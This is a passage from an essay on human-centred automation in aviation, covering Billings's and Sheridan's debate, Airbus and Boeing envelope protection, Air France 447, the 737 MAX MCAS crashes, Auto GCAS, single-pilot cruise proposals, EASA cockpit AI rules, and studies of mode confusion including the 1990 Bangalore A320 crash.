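Human-centred design in the broader sense can produce a system with no operator. A designer who starts from people's abilities might conclude that nobody can watch a dependable machine for years and then respond within seconds to its first fault. Bainbridge reasoned this way when she recommended automatic shutdown for plants that could stop simply and cheaply.

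Billings also had an empirical argument for keeping pilots. When he asked whether it might be easier and cheaper to build machines that did the whole job, he answered that weather, aircraft and automation all go wrong in ways nobody predicts, while people can pick out faint signals, reason under uncertainty and learn from experience. In July 1989, for example, a United Airlines DC-10 lost its tail engine and, with it, all three hydraulic systems that moved its flight controls. The crew used the two remaining engines to steer to Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

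Six years later, NASA test pilots landed an MD-11 while a computer controlled it using only engine thrust. Engineers can often automate the response to a failure after it has happened once, so the crew's advantage is mainly in handling new kinds of failure. The value of that advantage depends on how often new kinds of failure occur and how often pilots crash working aircraft. Billings himself called human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents.

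*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, offers a more useful test than the definition. If designers can specify completely how a system should operate, a computer will run it faster and more reliably, and a person adds little. The more unpredictable and ambiguous the task, the more a person can contribute.

Billings set a far stricter test, which required designers to prove conclusively that automation would have no inadequacies or failures before aviation considered letting it bypass pilots or controllers. No machine or pilot could pass that test. A fairer one would be whether removing the operator would reduce the total harm. Someone, perhaps the airline or the manufacturer, would still have to answer for the flight, and Billings's chain of reasoning could then start again from what they must know and be able to do.

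### Oxymoron or common sense?

In 1995 Sheridan raised the main objection in the title of a paper, *Human centered automation: oxymoron or common sense?* People who used the phrase usually wanted a person to monitor the automation, supervise it and step in when it failed. But it had become evident that people may not do these jobs well, so automation designed around operators could give them work they were poorly suited to.

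Each of the ten meanings that Sheridan had distinguished by 2002 also runs into difficulty.

| What "human-centred" might mean | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Give people and machines the tasks that suit each best | Setting up the machine can take longer than doing the task by hand |
| Keep the operator in the control loop | Some tasks are safer if people keep their hands off |
| Keep the operator as the final authority | Under pressure, the operator may wrongly cancel a safety function |
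| Make the operator supervise automatic systems | Direct manual control is sometimes better |
| Make the job easier or more enjoyable | A pleasant job is not always a safe or productive one |
| Give the operator as much power as possible | More power for the operator need not improve the result |
| Help the operator trust the automation | Too much trust is as harmful as too little |
| Tell the operator everything he or she might want to know | Too much information is overwhelming |
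| Reduce human error and variation to a minimum | People need some room for error in order to learn |
| Find the best combination of person and machine for the system's stated objectives | Designers seldom have clearly stated objectives |

A designer also cannot pursue all ten at once. Minimising variation in what operators do, for example, is hard to reconcile with giving them as much power as possible.

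The point about final authority is the most serious for Billings, because his principles depend on it. Nuclear plants have safety functions that operators cannot override, and few people would call that a design fault. Billings himself allowed some exceptions. For example, he accepted that only automation could safely land an aircraft in very poor visibility, provided the pilots could monitor the approach and break it off.

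He had also anticipated Sheridan's objection that people monitor badly, which is why he insisted on keeping pilots involved. He wanted them to have meaningful tasks throughout the flight, and warned against inventing chores to keep them busy. This answered the objection in principle, but he had no tested way to provide such tasks. He wrote that few tasks are more soporific than watching an automated aircraft drone on for hours over an ocean, and he called keeping pilots interested the foremost challenge for designers. Sheridan's objection therefore still held on long flights.

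Another reply is that the doctrine is about fairness as well as performance. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014), Dekker restated Billings's principles with air traffic controllers in place of pilots. He recalled the 1990s plans for "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes. The planners accepted that controllers could not detect every conflict among these routes and would have to rely on automation, yet the controller would still be held responsible if two aircraft collided. Billings had objected that you cannot hold people responsible for something they lack full authority over. Dekker called this an ethical dilemma as well as a technical one.

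Sheridan's evidence strengthens this argument, because if people are bad at monitoring, it is even less fair to blame a controller for missing what the automation missed. But the argument requires only that whoever has authority also has responsibility. A country could meet that requirement by making the automation's supplier answer for missed conflicts, and Dekker gives little reason to prefer leaving authority and responsibility with the controller. He also made the practical point that automation moves human error elsewhere without removing it. Dekker was not a neutral judge of the doctrine, since he had been Billings's research assistant and had written a chapter of the book with him (Billings and Dekker 1996, *Advanced and novel automation concepts for the future aviation system*).

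### From principles to rules

The FAA adopted much of the doctrine. In *Human Factors Design Guide Update*, Ahlstrom, Longo and Truitt (2001) rewrote the agency's automation guidelines and credited several to Billings. They used "shall" for rules with authoritative backing and "should" for good practice that might involve trade-offs. Designers "shall" keep the user in command, give users an active role through meaningful tasks, and help them carry out their responsibilities. The general preference for human-centred over technology-centred automation is only a "should", and applies "where appropriate".

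The FAA also adopted Billings's reasons for keeping the user in command, but it made one of his guidelines stricter. In 1991 he had advised designers to automate a function only if they had a good reason, and to weigh the gain in the pilot's capabilities against the loss of involvement. Under the FAA's version, automation must improve performance without reducing human involvement at all. Taken literally, that would forbid an ordinary autopilot, which is designed to reduce the pilot's involvement in flying.

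The FAA wrote the guide mainly for designers of its own ground systems and equipment, so principles that Billings had derived from the duties of airline captains now applied to the equipment of controllers and maintenance technicians. The nuclear industry borrowed them too. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* draws on Billings's work as an alternative to a technology-centred approach, which might introduce new kinds of human error into power plants.

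Binding rules for airliner cockpits came in 2013, when the FAA's certification standards began to require that the crew's equipment behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" and that crews be able to intervene as their task demands. These requirements match two of Billings's principles, although the regulation doesn't derive them from the pilot's responsibility. They are easier to test than a general demand for human-centred design, because an evaluator can check in a simulator whether pilots know what the aircraft will do next.

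In 2021 MITRE urged designers of autonomous aircraft to apply the lessons of the twentieth century to avoid repeating its mistakes. Many of those lessons, such as making failures obvious, would apply to whoever supervises the aircraft from the ground, but the rule that the pilot must be in command cannot apply unchanged to an aircraft with no pilot.

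## Who has the final say in the cockpit, from the A320 to flights with one pilot

Billings thought automation should block a pilot only for compelling reasons. Airbus decided in the 1980s that preventing a stall was a compelling enough reason, but Boeing disagreed when it designed the 777 a few years later. The two companies' airliners still differ on this.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Both companies used fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. Designers can then add envelope protection, software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits of angle of attack, speed and load. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the wing stalls. Load is the force on the aircraft in a manoeuvre, measured in multiples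 of its weight (g).

The flight computers on the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, impose hard limits on what the pilot can do. A pilot who holds the sidestick fully back gets only the largest angle of attack the computers allow. The computers also prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pulling more than 2.5 g. Pilots can bypass these limits only by switching off some of the computers.

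The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has soft limits that a pilot can exceed with enough force. The control wheel pushes back against the pilot's hands past 35 degrees of bank, and the control column becomes harder to pull near a stall.

Airbus reasons that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain immediately needs the steepest climb the wing can give. In an older aircraft the pilot has to pull back carefully, because pulling slightly too far stalls the wing. The A320's software is designed to prevent that stall, so the pilot can pull all the way back. When Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River without engine power in 2009, American investigators credited this protection with letting him pull fully back without stalling. They also found that another feature of the software had weakened his last nose-up commands, although the wing still had some margin before a stall.

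Boeing makes the pilot the final authority because designers can't foresee every emergency. Supporters of this approach cite the China Airlines 747 that rolled and dived in 1985. The captain pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice the A320's limit, and landed with bent wings and parts of the tail missing. A hard limit might have made that recovery impossible, but nobody knows whether a gentler pull would have been enough, and at 5 g the wings could have broken off. Envelope protection might also have kept the aircraft out of the dive.

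A hard limit depends on accurate measurements. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle during a climb out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. It lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They later restored normal handling by switching off one of the units that processed the readings. With soft limits, they could have overridden the false protection by applying more force to the controls.

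### What accident statistics can show

According to Airbus's figures, loss of control causes far fewer fatal accidents on fly-by-wire airliners with envelope protection than on the previous generation. This is some evidence for protection in general, but it does not favour hard limits over soft ones, because the newer group includes Boeing's airliners with soft limits.

Comparing individual types doesn't show which approach is safer either. In Boeing's annual accident summaries, the A320 family and the 737 generation before the MAX have similar rates of roughly one fatal accident per ten million departures. That 737 generation isn't fly-by-wire and has no hard limits.

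Crashes are also too rare to reveal a modest difference. Suppose two types each make 100 million flights, and the true rate for both is one fatal accident per ten million. We would expect ten accidents each, but chance alone could easily produce seven for one and thirteen for the other. In most of those accidents the pilot would never have reached a limit, so even fewer would bear on the question. Airlines, routes and training would differ between the types too. The figures also leave out flights on which a limit prevented a crash, or on which a pilot saved the aircraft by going past one.

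### Air France 447

The protections can also stop working. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The flight was long enough to need a third pilot, so the captain was resting while two copilots stayed in the cockpit. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its final report of July 2012.

The A330 measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. In normal operation, its flight control computers use the middle of three measured speeds. If one speed strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers reject both and switch from "normal law", which has full protection, to "alternate law", in which the aircraft can stall. An engineer might propose the same three-sensor arrangement for the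 invented chemical plant. It copes well with one bad sensor, but over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked several probes at about the same time.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The displayed speed drops from about 275 knots to 60. The copilot at the controls pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
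| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The copilot applies full thrust and pulls up |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft reaches the sea |

The original failure was mild. Ice usually blocks a probe for only a minute or two, and the aircraft had been cruising level. The crew needed to make moderate corrections and follow a memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed. Neither copilot called for the procedure, and the aircraft left its safe flight envelope in under a minute.

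The cockpit displays gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back several times, and BEA thought they might have encouraged the copilot to keep the nose up. No instrument displayed the angle of attack directly.

The stall warning was misleading. To prevent false alarms, the designers had programmed the computers to treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. In the deep stall the measured speed fell below that, so the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

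On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to approach a stall. The A330 lacked this cue in alternate law and could slow down and stall without any movement of the stick. The certifying authorities had accepted this behaviour because the aircraft had envelope protection, but the behaviour remained when the protection was lost. BEA also thought it possible that the copilot still held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

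The accident is not clear evidence against hard limits, because the same pull would not have stalled the aircraft if normal law had been working. The 777 also loses its protections when its computers lack valid speeds. But a Boeing's two control columns move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks are not linked, so although the second copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, he had no easy way of knowing how hard his colleague was pulling.

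Neither copilot had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so the crew's problem was not only skill decay. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. BEA found that crews in earlier airspeed failures had also tended to treat the stall warning as false, and had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for such failures. Those flights had ended safely, so Airbus, Air France and the authorities had regarded the procedure as sufficient protection. The safety case depended on a surprised crew first steadying the aircraft and then quickly diagnosing the fault. On flight 447 the crew failed to steady the aircraft, which made the diagnosis impossible.

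French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court faulted the companies for not dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Billings derived the pilot's authority from the pilot's responsibility, but on the appeals court's view, a pilot can be in command while the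 manufacturer and the airline are to blame for what the pilot was not equipped to do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing, the company that gave pilots the final say, then built software that could defeat them. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack the engine casings produced extra lift, which made the control column easier to pull just when certification rules require it to get harder. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

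1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one on any flight.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt and reverse this with thumb switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.

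In earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the tail from moving the nose down. Boeing had to remove that safeguard for MCAS, which was meant to work while the pilot was pulling. To stop MCAS permanently, the crew had to flip two cutoff switches between the seats, and they then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing left MCAS out of both the pilots' manual and the short computer course for those who already flew the 737. It had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

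On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot was also in the cockpit, and the crew eventually used the cutoff switches and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times without finding the cause, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

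Boeing then told airlines to respond to such a failure with the existing procedure for a runaway tail, and soon afterwards told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. That crew did flip the cutoff switches, but with the engines still at takeoff thrust, the aircraft was going so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They apparently switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the MAX that month.

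In November 2020 the FAA approved a redesign.

| | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | MCAS used one | MCAS compares two and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | As long as the reading stayed high | Once for each high reading |
| Strength | Repeated movements could overpower the pilot's pull | The pilot can always counter it with the column |
| Alert that the sensors disagree | Worked only on aircraft with an optional display | Works on every aircraft |
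| Training | Computer course that omitted MCAS | Simulator session that includes it |

Shutting MCAS off makes sense because its job is to adjust how the column feels, and the aircraft is safer without it than when it activates falsely.

### Which faults were about people

MCAS broke several of Billings's principles. The pilots were not informed, and they could not predict the system, because it started again every time they thought they had stopped it. They were also not fully in command, because it could outlast and overpower them.

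Other faults were bad engineering by any standard, human-centred or technocentric. MCAS could push an airliner into a dive but relied on one sensor, which a technocentric engineer would also find unacceptable. Boeing first planned a much weaker MCAS, limited to 0.6 degrees, and did not properly redo the safety analysis when it strengthened the system. A software error had disabled the alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree on most aircraft, and the false reading on the Lion Air aircraft came from a badly calibrated sensor.

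The sensor comparison is the only change that would probably have prevented both crashes regardless of what the pilots knew. Better information might have saved the Lion Air flight, but information alone was not enough for the Ethiopian crew, who followed a version of the right procedure and still lost the aircraft.

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond involved both kinds of fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Business Jet Traveler adds that the assumptions included how fast pilots would react. Boeing had allowed about four seconds for a pilot to recognise and counter a false activation. In one of its own simulator tests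 in 2012, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In effect, Boeing used the pilot as the backup for a single sensor, but it did not tell pilots this or heed its own test of whether they could do it. A designer who started with what the pilot must know and do would have had to face that problem early.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Some automation saves lives by taking control from the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground.

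The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and keeps calculating an escape in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. According to DefenceTalk, it acts only when a collision is imminent, so it waits until almost the last moment at which the escape would still work. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that on the F-35 the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes over, steers clear and hands control back. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

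The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because fighter pilots would have switched off anything that interfered with low flying. The system waits so long to act that a conscious pilot who is flying well should hardly ever notice it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those accidents. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The individual rescues are more convincing than the estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*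 describes one in which the pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled the aircraft upright.

Auto GCAS and MCAS both act without the pilot's consent. But Auto GCAS takes over only when the pilot has almost no time left to avoid a crash, and if the pilot is unconscious, it takes no authority away. A false activation of Auto GCAS usually just spoils a manoeuvre, because it sends the aircraft up, whereas a false activation of MCAS sent an airliner towards the ground. Billings's demand for compelling reasons to limit the pilot's authority holds up well here, provided that designers weigh the harm from false activations when they judge those reasons.

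The override does not prevent a crash that the pilot intends. In March 2015 the copilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into the French Alps, killing 150 people. The A320's hard limits did not prevent this because they guard against stalls and overloads, not controlled descents into mountains. Only a system that the pilot could not override would have stopped him, but a well-meaning pilot would be unable to correct such a system if its map or position data were wrong.

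### One pilot awake

Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Both pilots would be present for takeoff and landing. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operation. Airbus said it would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. It could also save money, because long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can always be on duty. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot is a separate and more distant proposal.

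EASA commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace centres. The study used interviews, a large survey of pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, gave three main reasons for concluding that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

The first was the loss of cross-checking. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport to divert to. The error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned and the two reviewed the decision together.

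A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. That is not very fast, but Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could recognise the full range of signs, such as confused speech or a change of skin colour. A camera can track drooping eyelids, though perhaps not behind sunglasses. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

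The resting pilot may think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the resting pilot has to wake, understand what is happening and put on a mask in that time. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average and the proposed solo periods last from two to two and a half hours.

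One result was less worrying. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just ended early. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. European guidance already allows something similar to a solo period, letting one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

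The conclusion is about missing evidence and does not show that solo cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants new cockpit technology and more research before it goes further. EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

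Pilots' unions go further than the study. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the transport workers' federation ITF calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Unions have jobs to protect, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. The charge of cost-cutting is hard to reconcile with the study, though, because Rutten and colleagues expected extra costs for equipment and training, and no clear financial gain unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

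Fatigue strengthens the unions' case. *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits* (Brémont, 2026) describes a survey published in October 2026, in which almost three-quarters of about 7,200 European pilots reported at least one microsleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. With two pilots on duty, one may be awake when the other nods off. A manufacturer could reply that planned sleep would leave pilots less tired, but the study could not establish whether it would.

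Air France 447 does not clearly support either side. With a crew of two and solo cruise, one pilot would have faced the frozen probes alone. But two pilots were in the cockpit, a third joined them, and none of them identified the stall. A second pilot is a valuable check only if he or she can see the first pilot's actions and understand what the aircraft is doing.

American regulators have recently moved towards larger crews, at least for small jets. On 29 September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that had let one pilot fly several Cessna Citation models certified for two (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

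### EASA's rules for cockpit AI

EASA is meanwhile writing rules for AI that might take over some of the second pilot's work. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes their status in September 2026. A first proposal, from November 2025, sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March, and a second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to "advanced automation", including operations in which the human user is remote or not present at all, but neither the first proposal nor the extended paper approves flights with one pilot.

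In September EASA exhibited ten AI systems chosen from fifty entries. One of them, FOR-DEC AI from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Its name resembles FORDEC, the decision method that the two simulator pilots used when they corrected the choice of airport. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the software's reasoning. Such a tool could restore part of the missing cross-check, but a tired pilot working alone would still have to consult it and notice when it was wrong.

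## Showing operators what the automation is doing: transparency since 1990

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, the psychologist Donald Norman (1989) argued that the real trouble with cockpit automation was poor feedback. He looked at some of the same accidents as critics in the 1980s but disagreed with their frequent conclusion that there was too much automation. Autopilots worked well in normal conditions, he argued, but gave the crew almost no sign of what they were doing, so the crew had no warning when the work was getting harder.

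Norman asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. To the captain, the flying is automatic in both cases. If an engine then slowly loses power, or fuel leaks from one wing, the aircraft keeps starting to roll. The autopilot turns the control wheel a little further each time, and the crew will notice only by chance. A first officer would have to make the same corrections, but would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

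The China Airlines 747 that rolled and dived in 1985 fits the first half of this comparison. For the second half, Norman used a crew's report from 1987. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer mentioned that fuel was dropping in a tank that should not have been feeding the engines. He did not know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. He had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll. The autopilot had masked an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds while fuel streamed off the wing.

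Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low, but the captain, who was incapacitated and possibly dead, did not reply. His silence seemed normal because he was the president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, and hardly ever answered such calls. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

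Norman took this as proof that automation was not the cause of the problem. It also shows that a human partner can be as uninformative as an autopilot, which makes his imagined first officer look rather idealised. The comparison was a thought experiment that he still planned to test. In an informal trial in a NASA simulator, a second officer failed to notice the turned control wheel even though he had read the report of the 1987 leak.

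### What better feedback would change

Norman explained the missing feedback by pointing out that the automation doesn't need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps the wings level is finished once the device does that. Showing the crew how much correction this takes is extra work, and seems pointless until something unexpected happens. Technocentric design therefore tends to produce opaque machines even if nobody wants them, because the operator's need for information is never on the list of functions to automate.

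Norman's argument is awkward for human-centred designers too, because if poor feedback is the problem, they don't have to give tasks back to the pilot as long as the pilot can see how the machine is doing them. Norman even thought that automation was "not powerful enough", because it could take over the normal work but could neither handle every abnormality nor discuss one with the crew. He wanted designers to make it either simpler or more intelligent. In a later essay, he warned that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete. He accepted that perfect automation would need no operator and therefore no feedback.

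However, feedback may not be enough to keep people alert, because a better display does not necessarily prevent the passivity that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness.

Norman also admitted that nobody knew how to give good feedback. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report an unusual correction of the wheel, but it was hard to design feedback for problems that nobody had anticipated in other systems. Alarms with fixed thresholds were already irritating crews. Norman wanted feedback that was closer to normal cockpit conversation, which he thought would require a kind of machine intelligence that existed only in laboratories.

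### Modes that pilots lost track of

While Norman was writing, airlines were replacing dials with screens and giving crews a flight management system, a computer that can fly a planned route from shortly after takeoff. Pilots could choose among many modes, and the computer could change modes by itself. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University used a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment to study how pilots coped with this on the Boeing 737-300 (Sarter and Woods, 1993, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*).

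They sent the survey to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours, yet 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among those who had flown another aircraft with this kind of cockpit, 42% were still surprised, compared with 72% of those who had not.

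The pilots also described surprises. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control held them at 29,000 and they did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the computer should have started the descent, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while they worked out why. Once they got it to descend, it dropped at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its planned path.

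Another 28 reports were about mode changes the pilots had not ordered. In a typical case, a pilot had selected a rate of climb or descent too steep to keep the speed within limits. The computer then changed to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate changed sharply without anyone touching the controls. Only 15% of the pilots answered the survey, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to answer, so the reports are better evidence of the kinds of surprise pilots had than of how common those surprises were.

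Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures but often could not explain why the procedures worked. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers had 20 pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with situations that tested their understanding. Fourteen of the pilots already flew the aircraft, and six were finishing their training.

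| Situation | What the 20 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with automatic throttles on | 16 did not mention disconnecting the throttles, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the mode labels during takeoff | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 remembered |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway | 7 knew no way to do it, and 3 knew all three ways |

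During the final approach, the experimenters also cut the signal that guides the aircraft to the runway. The matching symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. People find it harder to notice that something has disappeared than to notice something new.

Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Some of the other results may overstate the danger, because the pilots were describing procedures rather than carrying them out. Two of the pilots who forgot to disconnect the throttles said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. Still, several pilots had overestimated their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

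In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) used the term "automation surprise" for when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding order, its displays give weak feedback, and the crew do not fully understand it. Crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, and by then they might have little time to recover.

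When Woods and Sarter took such cases to designers, some replied that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. In many of these cases, nothing was in fact broken. An Airbus manager quoted by FlightGlobal also attributed some of the problem to pilots not realising how important the line of mode labels on their main display was. But if trained pilots regularly overlook the label that shows what the aircraft will do, the design is part of the problem too.

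### Thirty-five seconds at Bangalore

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 with 146 people on board approached Bangalore in good weather. A pilot qualifying as captain was flying by hand, and a check pilot beside him was operating the control panel. The Government of India's *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), which reproduces the court of inquiry's findings, lists no reported defect in the aircraft before the flight.

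The difference between two modes was central to the accident. In vertical speed mode, the pilot selects a rate of descent and the computer varies the engine power to hold a target speed, which was 132 knots on this approach. In open descent mode, the computer leaves the engines at idle, and the speed depends on how steeply the pilot points the nose down. Open descent mode works well for a long descent from cruising height, but close to the runway, a pilot who raises the nose to avoid landing short will lose speed, and the computer will not add power to restore it.

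According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, the pilot asked for a descent of 700 feet a minute. The check pilot probably turned the altitude knob instead of the vertical speed knob next to it, selecting an altitude of 700 feet, far below the runway. The computer changed to open descent. The court considered this the most likely explanation but could not confirm it because the flight recorder did not store the panel settings.

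| Seconds before impact | Height | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 512 feet | Just above 132 knots | The pilot asks for 700 feet a minute, and the engines go to idle |
| 24 | About 300 feet | 125 knots | The check pilot remarks that the aircraft is in idle open descent |
| 14 | About 200 feet | 118 knots | One flight director is off but the other is still on, so the engines stay at idle |
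| 12 | 175 feet | 114 knots | The stall protection becomes active, and the pilot begins to pull back |
| 8 | 135 feet | 109 knots | The computers order full power |
| 7 | About 125 feet | 106 knots | The pilot says they are going down and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 | Ground | 113 knots | The aircraft hits a golf course 2,800 feet short of the runway |

The A320's hard limits kept the aircraft from stalling, as Airbus had designed them to do, but the automatic order for full power came too late. The engines needed about eight seconds to go from idle to full power, and 92 people died in the crash.

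The crew misunderstood the mode for about eleven seconds, until the check pilot recognised it and said so 24 seconds before impact. The two pilots then tried to change the mode. Switching off both flight directors would have made the computer restore the power, but the pilot switched off only his own. Either of them could have pushed the thrust levers forward, and the court found that doing so even nine seconds before impact would have prevented the crash. Nobody mentioned the speed during this period.

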